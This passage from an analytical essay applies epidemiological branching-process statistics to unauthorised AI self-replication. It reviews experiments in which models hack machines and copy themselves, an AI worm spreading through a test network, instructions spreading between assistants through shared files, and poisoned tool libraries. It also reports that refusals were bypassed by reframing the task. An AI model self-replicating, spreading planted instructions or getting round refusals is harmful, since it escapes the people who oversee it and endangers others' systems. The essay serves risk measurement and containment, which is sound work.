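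The controls themselves can cause this. Suppose a new safeguard halves the reproduction of the nine safer agents but does not affect the riskier one. Without the safeguard, Cadotte calculates 4.8 expected unauthorised spawns over eight generations. With it, the expected number falls to about 4.3 if the safer agents become fewer and the population therefore has fewer chances to spawn. But the number rises to about 22 if the system keeps offering ten chances per generation and the riskier agents take those that the safer ones leave. A scheduler that refills every empty slot would put an operator in the second case.

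## Experiments on copying between machines

The experiments published up to late 2026 measure how often a model can set up a working copy on another machine when told to. They do not measure R. In the earliest tests, researchers gave the model access to the other machine. Later the model had to break in first, and by the summer of 2026 researchers were letting agents act freely in whole test networks. The researchers controlled all the machines involved.

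### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University told two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a working, separate copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. In one scenario, the researchers also told the model to program its copy to copy itself. With so few trials, nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. In a second Fudan study, by Pan and colleagues (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. As in the first study, the model had direct access to the target.

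RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the skills needed for copying separately, with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up on new computers, and staying there for long periods. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. It also cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail to copy itself from start to finish. If copying takes five steps and a model manages each 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time.

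### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence, from hacking a machine to running a language model on it. They work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In the main test, an agent faced one target machine running a web application with a single deliberate flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, and install a language model there along with its harness and instructions. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered a query.

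| Model doing the copying | Model installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
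| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The samples are small. A 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 65% to 90%, and one for GPT-5.4 from 20% to 50%.

The Claude and GPT models run on hosted servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install instead. The 81% is therefore the rate at which Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. Any further copying would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs.

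The last two columns differ because some models often refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring ability, but a copy that refuses to spread has no offspring, so the rate over all runs may be better for estimating R. That rate is unstable, though, because refusals vary with the target and the prompt. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% against the third. The researchers could also get round refusals by presenting the task as a contest or a safety evaluation. If all the copies in a cascade carry the same instructions, they may mostly refuse or mostly comply, which would be a shared shock. Someone who wants an open model to spread can also remove its refusals with further training.

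The better Claude models differed mainly in how well they did after breaking in. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 of the runs it accepted but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months later, took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29. Improvement at getting the installed model to run therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise from 16% to 81%. An outside commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* regarded this rapid improvement as the real news.

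Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. From machines that Qwen3.5-122B had set up itself, the success rate was 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third, compared with 19% at the first. Each hop involved a different flaw, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, with no human help. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

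The chain shows that a copy can inherit everything it needs to repeat the process, but it does not measure how often copies succeed. If each hop had the 33% success rate of the main test, only about one attempt in 27 would complete all three hops. Each machine also had only one other machine to attack, so no copy could have more than one offspring.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, objected that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects the results to look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely concede this. Each of their targets had one easy flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection, and log-in details were easier to find than usual. They also gave the agent the target's address. On the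 open internet, the agent would have to find a machine that it could reach and break into, with a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model. The researchers think this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

O'Reilly's other objection is that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be extremely conspicuous. This is convincing for an ordinary office network, but less so for the machines that could actually host these models, since, as the paper points out, large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI on GPU servers. Smaller models also need smaller transfers. The objection about soft targets is more serious, because it means we can infer almost nothing about well-defended machines from the 81% figure.

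### A network of 33 machines

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto reported an experiment in which the program had to choose its own targets (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The team built a worm around an open model small enough to run on one GPU and released it in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They had seeded the machines with common real-world weaknesses but gave the worm no advance information about them.

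The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. The share of machines is 70%. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

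R was above one in this network, at least at first. The runs averaged 20.4 new copies, with little variation between them. If each copy had started at most one other on average, the expected number of new copies would have been at most one per generation, or seven in all.

We would expect an R above one from this design, because the researchers had put weaknesses throughout the network and the copies had a week to find them. If only one machine in 20 had been vulnerable, the whole network would have held one or two targets, and no worm could have had 20 descendants. The experiment is strong evidence that a small model can find different ways into different machines and keep spreading for several generations. It doesn't show whether the same worm's R would be above or below one in a particular company.

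The worm also made two of the kinds of copy described at the start. On machines with a suitable GPU, it installed the language model. Weaker machines ran only the agent software and sent their prompts to a captured GPU machine. A defender who removed that machine would cut off every copy that relied on it, at least until those copies found another. Guan and colleagues, however, stress that the worm had no single central point to shut down.

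In *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a full attack in this experiment at about 37%. That is well below the 62% of machines that the worm eventually reached, but a copy that fails can try again. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, three attempts would succeed against 75% of targets. Real attempts on one machine are unlikely to be independent, since whatever defeated the first may defeat the others. Still, the success rate per attempt can seriously understate how many targets a copy will take if it has time to keep trying.

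The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model was trained. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they target stops them. If a worm can learn from new warnings, each warning may suddenly expose more machines to all its copies until the owners install the patch.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they withheld details that could help someone build another. A real attacker would probably try to hide a worm, so in that respect the test may understate the danger. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

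### Cheap devices and the end-of-year forecast

A network of office computers has far more computing power than a house full of smart appliances. In their October 2026 post, Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, ask whether AI could spread without any powerful machines. The post combines several tests, whose results are easy to mix up.

In one test on unfamiliar hardware, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got a language model running on eight of nine types of machine, from hobbyist boards to servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It did not have to break into the machines.

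In another experiment, on weak hardware, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, a copying attempt that needed 100,000 tokens would take three days. People, not an AI agent, had divided the model between the boxes, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*.

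The replication test used eight simulated Android devices in a cloud service. An agent running on GLM-5.2, a very large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to move from one device to the next and set up a language model on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers left the devices unlocked, which made the intrusion step trivial, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes them as calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

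GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so in this test it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. Tom's Hardware points out that no other open model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. Whoever controlled the separate server could have stopped the cascade by switching off that server. The threat Anthropic describes, a small model that spreads without a central server, has therefore not appeared in any of its tests.

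Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, makes a similar complaint in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He calls the self-replication framing "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split a model across several devices. He also notes that the network was simulated and the intrusion was trivial. He expects self-replicating models to arrive, but thinks they will mainly change who does the work of building a botnet. Mirai, the 2016 botnet that he studied, already ran on routers and cameras with different chips, though people had to adapt it for each type.

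Evidence from Bailey's own field partly answers the point about trivial intrusion. Criminals have repeatedly captured huge numbers of cheap devices without AI. According to Wallstreetcn, a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million at its peak, many of them TV boxes like the ones Anthropic bought. Breaking into such devices may therefore be easier than breaking into a company's servers, though that doesn't make it trivial.

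Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the copies' combined output would match that of only about 40 high-end data-centre chips. The grouping would also make it harder for copies to spread. If a copy needs 15 boxes, it has to capture 15 more to start another, so a copy that takes over ten boxes in its lifetime has an R of about 0.67 at best. A copy also stops if any of its boxes goes offline, unless spare boxes hold the missing parts of the model. If each box has a 95% chance of staying on for a day, the chance that all 15 do is only 46%.

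Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to have a doubling time of days, which presupposes that R is above one. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the network would keep growing if compromised devices infected enough others, but nobody has tested whether they would.

The post also forecasts that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after". When Anthropic published the post on 12 October 2026, small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

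In Palisade's experiment five months earlier, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, had already copied itself from machine to machine, but it had a known target and a data-centre GPU at every hop. No small model has yet been shown to do the same on hardware costing $55.

Outside experts disagree less about the forecast than the headlines suggest. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports the sharpest criticism, from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber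 Security Centre, who saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He is right about the TV-box test on its own. The GLM-5.2 result is more worrying, and the important question is how quickly models small enough to run on the devices they capture will gain the same ability.

### From a success rate to R

It is tempting to read an 81% success rate as an R of 0.81, or to read any high success rate as a sign that copies would spread out of control. Both readings leave out most of the calculation. A copy has to find targets before someone removes it, and only some of those targets will be vulnerable. Roughly,

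R = targets tried before removal × share vulnerable × success rate against a vulnerable target.

Suppose a copy tries 20 targets before removal and 5% of them are vulnerable. It then meets one vulnerable target on average, so R equals the success rate. With an 81% success rate, the average cascade has about five copies. With a 33% success rate, the average is 1.5. The next table varies the number of targets tried and the share that are vulnerable.

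| Targets tried before removal | Share vulnerable | R at 81% success | R at 33% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 5% | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8.1 | 3.3 |

Whether a copy tries 20 targets or 100 matters more here than whether it runs the best model in Palisade's test or one that succeeds less than half as often. Even raising the success rate from 81% to the maximum of 100% increases R by less than a quarter, whereas a faster or longer-lived copy could try many times more targets.

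The calculation assumes that each new copy is as capable as its parent. That assumption fails in Palisade's test with Opus 4.6, where the new copy runs on the weaker Qwen3.5-122B. With 20 targets, 5% of them vulnerable, Opus would start 0.81 copies on average, and each of those would start an average of 0.19 more. The average cascade would then have two copies, counting the original agent, instead of the five that the calculation gives. The calculation is more appropriate for a model that installs its own weights, such as Qwen3.6-27B.

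No experiment has measured the first two factors in real networks. The researchers set them when they designed the tests. Palisade gave each agent one target and made sure it was vulnerable. Anthropic provided eight unlocked devices, and the Toronto team filled its network with weaknesses. Researchers have measured the third factor, but only on machines they had prepared. Real machines that count as vulnerable may be harder to take over, or may lack the hardware to run a copy.

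The number of targets a copy tries depends on how fast it works and how long it lasts. Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that kept up that pace for ten days could make between 240 and 480 attempts. If 5% of targets were vulnerable and 33% of attempts on those succeeded, 240 attempts would give an R of about 4. But the ten-day median comes from ordinary intrusions, and a copy that moves 100 gigabytes at a time might not last nearly as long. The pace also excludes the time spent looking for targets, a step the experiment skipped.

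In all these experiments, people told the models to spread. Without that instruction, a model might never try, and the number of targets tried would be zero. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested did attempt it when the researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. The institute's finding is reassuring about accidental spread, but not about a person releasing a worm on purpose.

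Even good measurements of each factor could give the wrong R if researchers took them from different copies. A network whose owners are slow to notice intruders is probably also slow to install patches, so copies may last longest where vulnerable machines are most common. Suppose that half of all copies land in well-run networks, where each copy tries five targets and 1% of targets are vulnerable, and half land in neglected networks, where each tries 35 and 9% are vulnerable. The averages are still 20 targets and 5%, and multiplying them by a success rate of 81% gives 0.81 again. But copies in the well-run networks start 0.04 others on average and those in the neglected networks start 2.55, so the true R is the average of the two, 1.3.

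## Measuring spread and unevenness from observed cascades

The calculation in the previous section combines separate factors to get R, and nobody has measured two of them in real networks. The alternative is to observe whole cascades and estimate R and k from them, as epidemiologists often do for diseases that cause many small outbreaks.

### R from a count

Suppose N introductions lead to C copies in all, including the introductions themselves. Other copies must have started the remaining C − N, so the average offspring number is

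R = (C − N)/C = 1 − 1/(mean cascade size).

If 40 introductions lead to 100 copies, counting the introductions themselves, the mean size is 2.5 and the estimate of R is 0.6. A full record of which copy started which gives the same estimate, because the estimate depends only on those two totals.

To estimate k as well, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith use maximum likelihood, which picks the values of R and k that make the observed data most probable. With a full record, they calculate that probability by multiplying the negative binomial probabilities of all the offspring numbers. With only the final sizes, they multiply the probabilities P(T = n) of all the cascades, using the size formula given earlier. The estimate of R is always 1 − 1/(mean size), whatever k is.

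In the monkeypox data, for example, investigators traced 147 of the 209 cases to animals. People had therefore infected the other 62, so R is 62/209, or 0.30. The 95% confidence interval is 0.21 to 0.42 with either kind of record.

The estimate of average spread is always below one if every observed cascade has ended. Its confidence interval can still extend past one, so the interval is more useful than the estimate for judging whether spread is subcritical.

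The width of the interval depends on k. The standard error of R is roughly √(σ²/C), where σ² is the variance of the offspring number and C is the total number of copies. At R = 0.8, 100 introductions produce about 500 copies. With even spread, the standard error is 0.04, which puts R between about 0.72 and 0.88. With k = 0.1, the standard error is 0.12 and the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.04. An operator would then need about nine times as many introductions to get the same precision as with even spread.

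Assuming even spread makes an estimate of R look more certain than it is. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated pairs of data sets with the same R and tested whether R had changed. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it raised one 10% to 16% of the time when they assumed that spread was more even than it really was.

### Why k needs more data

Most of the information about k comes from the few copies that start many others. At R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, about 8.5% of copies start 80% of new copies, so a record of 30 copies will typically include two or three such copies. A record that happens to include none will make spread look even.

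Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, tested how accurately k can be estimated by simulating 10,000 data sets for each of many combinations of mean, k and sample size. For k of one or less, 100 offspring numbers were enough for an accurate estimate. With 30, the typical estimate was about right but some were far too high, and with ten the estimates were unreliable. Most errors overestimated k, which makes spread look more even than it is, and this is the more dangerous error for containment.

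Final sizes give a less precise estimate of k than a full record does. For monkeypox, the full record gives a k of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.75. The sizes give almost the same estimate, 0.36, but the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.57. If a group of AI copies had R = 0.8 and a k anywhere in that wider interval, the cut-off size could be anywhere from 58 to 309 copies.

### A worked case: instructions in shared files

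The most detailed measurements of R and k among AI agents come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). In that study, an instruction spread between existing assistants through shared files. No model copied itself, and no assistant started another. An assistant's offspring number here is the number of other assistants that picked up the instruction from its files.

The researchers simulated three communities of 30 people, each with a personal assistant that had a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but they read and wrote files that their users exchanged. Each simulation allowed up to 60 time steps and about 190 tasks. At the start, the researchers gave three assistants a file containing the instruction. They ran each community once with each of four models, for a total of 12 runs. They counted an assistant as infected once it had saved the instruction's goal to memory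 or written it into a file.

| Model | Assistants infected by step 15 | Their average offspring number (early R) | R for steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

By the end of each run, the instruction had reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. Early R was above one for every model, then fell below one as uninfected assistants became scarce. Some fall was inevitable because, with three introductions and at most 30 infections in a run, the average R over the whole run can hardly exceed 0.9.

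The same shortage affects the early figures. An assistant infected at step 10 could keep spreading the instruction until the run ended after 50-odd steps, and by then most of its possible targets already had it. In a much larger community, early R would probably have been higher.

The samples are small, with 19 to 30 early infections per model. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 19 assistants with evenly spread offspring would give a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes values below one. The 103 early infections from all four models together are stronger evidence that early R is above one. Their average is 1.66, with a range of about 1.2 to 2.1 if k is 0.79, the value the researchers fitted to the pooled data. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it, early R for that model would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

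### How uneven the spread was

Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance alone produces a lot of unevenness when assistants infect fewer than one other on average. If every assistant infected 0.9 others on average, about 41% would infect no others and the top 20% would cause about 53% of transmissions. The observed spread was more uneven than that, but not dramatically.

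Timing explains part of the difference, because assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others. Including them makes spread look more uneven. To check this, the researchers counted only assistants infected by step 30, which had about 20 steps left. Of these, 43% still infected no others, and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

Much of the rest came from some assistants' files circulating more widely than others. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run. But when the same communities ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others. Luna reproduced the goal in its files less often than GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so being widely read may have mattered less. In this experiment k depended on both the model and the setting, so neither alone would be enough to predict it.

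Luna's k of over 1,000 means the fit showed no overdispersion, but the sample is too small to rule it out. About 60 Luna assistants became infected across the three runs. If k were really 2 and each assistant infected 0.8 others on average, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of the 60 infected more than three others.

R also depended heavily on people's file-sharing habits, which the researchers had to invent. In a separate set of 36 smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected.

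### Cascades that observers cut short

Observers often stop recording before a cascade ends, so the record gives only a minimum for its final size. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*, and it makes the estimate of R too low. Suppose R is 0.8 but the record ends after two generations beyond the introduction. The average recorded size is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44, and the formula gives an R of 0.59. Even after five generations, it gives only 0.73.

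Unfinished cascades need a different term in the likelihood. A finished cascade of 12 copies contributes the probability that the final size is exactly 12, while one still running at 12 copies contributes the probability that it is at least 12. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* adjusts in a similar way for clusters that might have grown after its data ended on 17 March. With a full record, one can instead leave out copies that started too late to finish spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* similarly gives no R for assistants infected after step 30.

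Censoring was severe in its 36 smaller simulations, which had at most 12 assistants and 20 time steps. The researchers recorded the longest chain of transmission in each run and treated it as unfinished if every assistant was infected or if the run ended within three steps of the last link. The chain was unfinished in 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They estimated the chance that a chain continues from one link to the next by dividing the number of continuations by the number of continuations plus genuine stops. The estimates were 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B, 84% for Kimi-K2.6 and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

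These percentages give the chance that a chain continues, not R. A chain continues if any one of several infected assistants passes the instruction on, so this chance can be close to 100% whether each assistant infects one other or five.

The researchers also estimate how many chains survive to each length, but their estimates are probably too high. When a run ends at the fourth link, their formula counts it as a chain that could have stopped there but not as one that did, which amounts to assuming that it would have reached a fifth. Because so many runs were unfinished, this assumption affects the estimates a lot.

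It can also be hard to tell when a cascade is over. In one run, a line of infections stalled for 23 steps and then spread to five more assistants, because its files were still in circulation.

### Missed copies and merged cascades

Missed copies can make estimates of R too low or too high, depending on how fully defenders trace the cascades they find. Suppose that R is 0.8, k is 0.1, and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing any given copy. They will notice at least one copy in only about 18% of cascades. If they record just the copies they notice, the average recorded size is 2.9 and R appears to be 0.65. If they trace the whole cascade after each discovery, the average is 22 and R appears to be 0.95, because they have counted the large cascades in full and missed most of the small ones.

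Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found the same two errors in simulations and concluded that estimates are fairly reliable when observers detect at least 80% of cases. Missing the small cascades also raises the estimate of k, because a large share of introductions that cause no further cases is one of the main signs of uneven spread. According to Lloyd-Smith, more data does not remove this bias. The estimate of k stays too high if copies that start no others go unnoticed more often than the rest. Missing offspring at random does less harm, because it lowers the estimate of R in proportion to the share missed and leaves the estimate of k unchanged on average.

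Studying only the outbreaks that grew can also bias estimates of R upward. Lloyd-Smith simulated cases with a true R of 0.5 and kept only outbreaks that reached a minimum size. The typical estimate of R from those outbreaks was above one. A security team that reconstructs only its worst incident could make the same mistake. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids it by including all 12 of its large runs.

Estimates can also be wrong when cascades merge. The 147 monkeypox introductions formed only 125 clusters because some clusters contained more than one person infected by an animal. Treating each cluster as a single cascade would raise R from 0.30 to 0.40 and make spread look more even. Estimating R correctly requires only the number of introductions in each cluster. The estimate of k also depends on how each cluster's cases divide among its introductions, so Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith added up the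 probabilities of every possible division.

Each of the 12 large runs began with three introductions, so the researchers had to reconstruct who infected whom. They assigned each infected assistant to the last file it had read before infection that either came from an infected assistant or was one of the original three. They could check the file itself in 24 cases, and it was infected in 23. This shows that the file could have passed on the instruction, but doesn't prove that it did. However, 90% of the infected assistants that had not received one of the original files had read no other file known to be infected, so there were usually few other possible sources.

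Attributing an infection to the wrong parent moves it from one assistant's total to another's. This does not change the overall average, but it can change k a lot, and it can change early R if only one of the two assistants was infected early. The same is true of human outbreaks. *Evaluating Transmission Heterogeneity and Super-Spreading Event of COVID-19* tried two methods of handling uncertain parentage among 135 cases in Tianjin. Both gave an R of 0.67, but their confidence intervals for k differed slightly.

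### Rates that resemble R

Other experiments on spread between agents report figures that are easy to mistake for R. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that pass between agents in conversation. In one set-up, pairs of agents met briefly, then lost their memory of the conversation but kept their files. The researchers fixed the number of meetings in each generation and counted how many led to a new infection.

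Agents that the researchers infected directly passed on the instruction in 61% of meetings. Agents infected later did so in 55% of meetings if the instruction was in the file that loads at the start of every session, and in 17% if it was in another file. Because 88% of these later agents had it in the file that loads every session, their average rate was about 50%.

That is a probability per meeting, and multiplying it by the number of meetings gives R. At 50%, R reaches one at two meetings per agent. The researchers set the number of meetings, so their results cannot show whether R would be above one elsewhere. The method also cannot be used to estimate k, because it divides the meetings equally among infected agents and so removes differences in how many contacts each one has. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for real cases on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several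 attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

In the EVOMAL experiments, Wu and colleagues planted eight harmful tools in a shared library where coding agents save the tools they write, then gave the agents 153 tasks. Depending on the model, the agents wrote harmful new tools in 20% to 42% of the tasks. That is 31 to 64 new tools, or about four to eight for each one planted. These ratios are closer to offspring numbers, but they depend on how long the experiment runs. With twice as many tasks, the planted tools would probably have had about twice as many offspring.

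Wu and colleagues also estimated R for a later experiment with five rounds of tasks and some turnover in the library. They multiplied three separately measured factors: the chance that an agent copies harmful code from a tool it retrieves, the number of times agents retrieve that tool per round, and the share of new tools that stay in the library. By this estimate, the harmful code should have kept spreading with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it died out. The copies suited the same narrow set of tasks and crowded one another out of the search results, so agents retrieved each copy much less often than if it had been the only one.

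### When no large cascade has appeared

An operator may care less about R and k than about the chance p that an introduction causes a cascade above some harmful size. The probability that N independent introductions all stay below that size is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A record of N introductions with no large cascade therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/N.

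If a hundred introductions produce no cascade of 500 copies, we can conclude only that the chance of one is below about 3%. At R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, the true chance is 0.07%, and confirming that it is no higher would take about 4,300 introductions with no such cascade. With even spread, the chance is 1.6 in 100 million, and confirming that would take almost 200 million introductions. Nobody will run that many trials, so any claim about very rare cascades has to rely on a model as well as on observed introductions.

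A trial counts towards N only if a large cascade was possible and observers would have seen it. The communities in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had 30 assistants each, so they provide no direct evidence about cascades of 100. The trials must also be independent. A thousand introductions under one software release count as only one test of whether a release can create dangerous conditions.

### Looking for a shared shock

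A fitted k can hide a shared shock. Lloyd-Smith warns that pooling data from unlike groups nearly always gives a k below the average of the groups' own values. If k is low in the pooled data but high within each group, much of the unevenness comes from differences between the groups' conditions.

Finished cascades are awkward to compare in this way, because their size alone determines their average offspring number. It is better to choose which copies to study before knowing how many others they will start. One could introduce ten copies together in each of many contained test runs, vary conditions such as the host, the software release and the monitor between runs, and count only the copies that each of the ten starts directly.

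Suppose, as in an earlier example, that R is 0.5 in 80% of cases and 2 in the other 20%. The average is 0.8, so a run of ten introductions starts eight copies on average. If each introduction draws its own R, the run totals have a variance of 11.6. If all ten share one draw, the variance is 44, nearly four times as high. With a shared draw, spread would look perfectly even within each run, but pooling the runs would give a k of about 1.8.

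The number of runs limits what such a test can find. If bad conditions occur 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing them, however many introductions each run contains. By the 3/N rule, a test needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing them at least once.

The smaller simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* hint at such differences between settings. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of infected assistants ranged from none to all, even among simulations with similar workloads. Chance could explain some of this, because the original file infected no assistants in about a fifth of these models' runs. The researchers ran each simulation twice with each model. If two runs of the same simulation resemble each other much more than runs of different simulations do, the setting itself is acting as a shared shock.

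## How far below one the average must be

According to Cadotte, Anthropic's stated objective is to keep unauthorized replication subcritical, with R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, below one, which still allows large cascades. It would be more useful to decide the largest cascade an operator can accept and calculate the target R from that.

### The four inputs

The calculation needs:

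- the number of introductions, N, over a period such as a year
- a size limit, which no cascade should reach
- a tolerance, the acceptable chance that any cascade in the period reaches the limit
- whatever the operator knows about k and about shared shocks.

The size limit and the tolerance are choices, but N and k have to be estimated, and N can be as hard to estimate as k. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber-security tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. That is about one in 47,000, though with only three cases the true rate could be nearly three times as high. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. These incidents were break-ins, not copying, but anyone counting introductions would also have to search for rare events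 and might miss some.

An error in N also distorts the estimate of R. In *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2014) could attribute 185 cases to as many as 37 introductions or as few as five. Their best estimate of R was 0.80 with 37 introductions and 1.12 with five. With 37, the estimate of k was about 0.004, and a single introduction had only a 0.32% chance of causing an outbreak of 150 or more cases, like the one in the city of Huejutla. The chance of at least one such outbreak across all 37 was 11%, so the Huejutla outbreak is not strong evidence against the lower R.

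### From a yearly tolerance to R

Let p be the chance that one introduction leads to a cascade at or above the size limit. If introductions are independent, the chance that at least one of N does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to the tolerance ε gives

p = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N),

which is very close to ε/N when ε is small. Using ε/N is safe even when introductions affect one another, because the chance of at least one large cascade can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

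Suppose an operator expects 10,000 introductions a year and wants at most a 1% chance a year that any cascade reaches 500 copies. Each introduction can then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of starting a cascade that large. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (Rapallo, Scalas and Terna, 2025) uses the geometric distribution, which gives an average wait of 1/p introductions, where p is the chance per introduction. Here that is a million introductions, or a century.

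The size formula of Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith gives the largest R that meets this requirement. With even spread, R can be about 0.83, which gives an average cascade of six copies. With k = 0.1, R can be only about 0.60, which gives an average of two and a half. An operator who assumed even spread and aimed for 0.83 would see about 13 cascades of 500 or more copies every year if k were really 0.1.

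The next table changes one input at a time, with R rounded down.

| Introductions a year | Size limit | Largest R, even spread | Largest R, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

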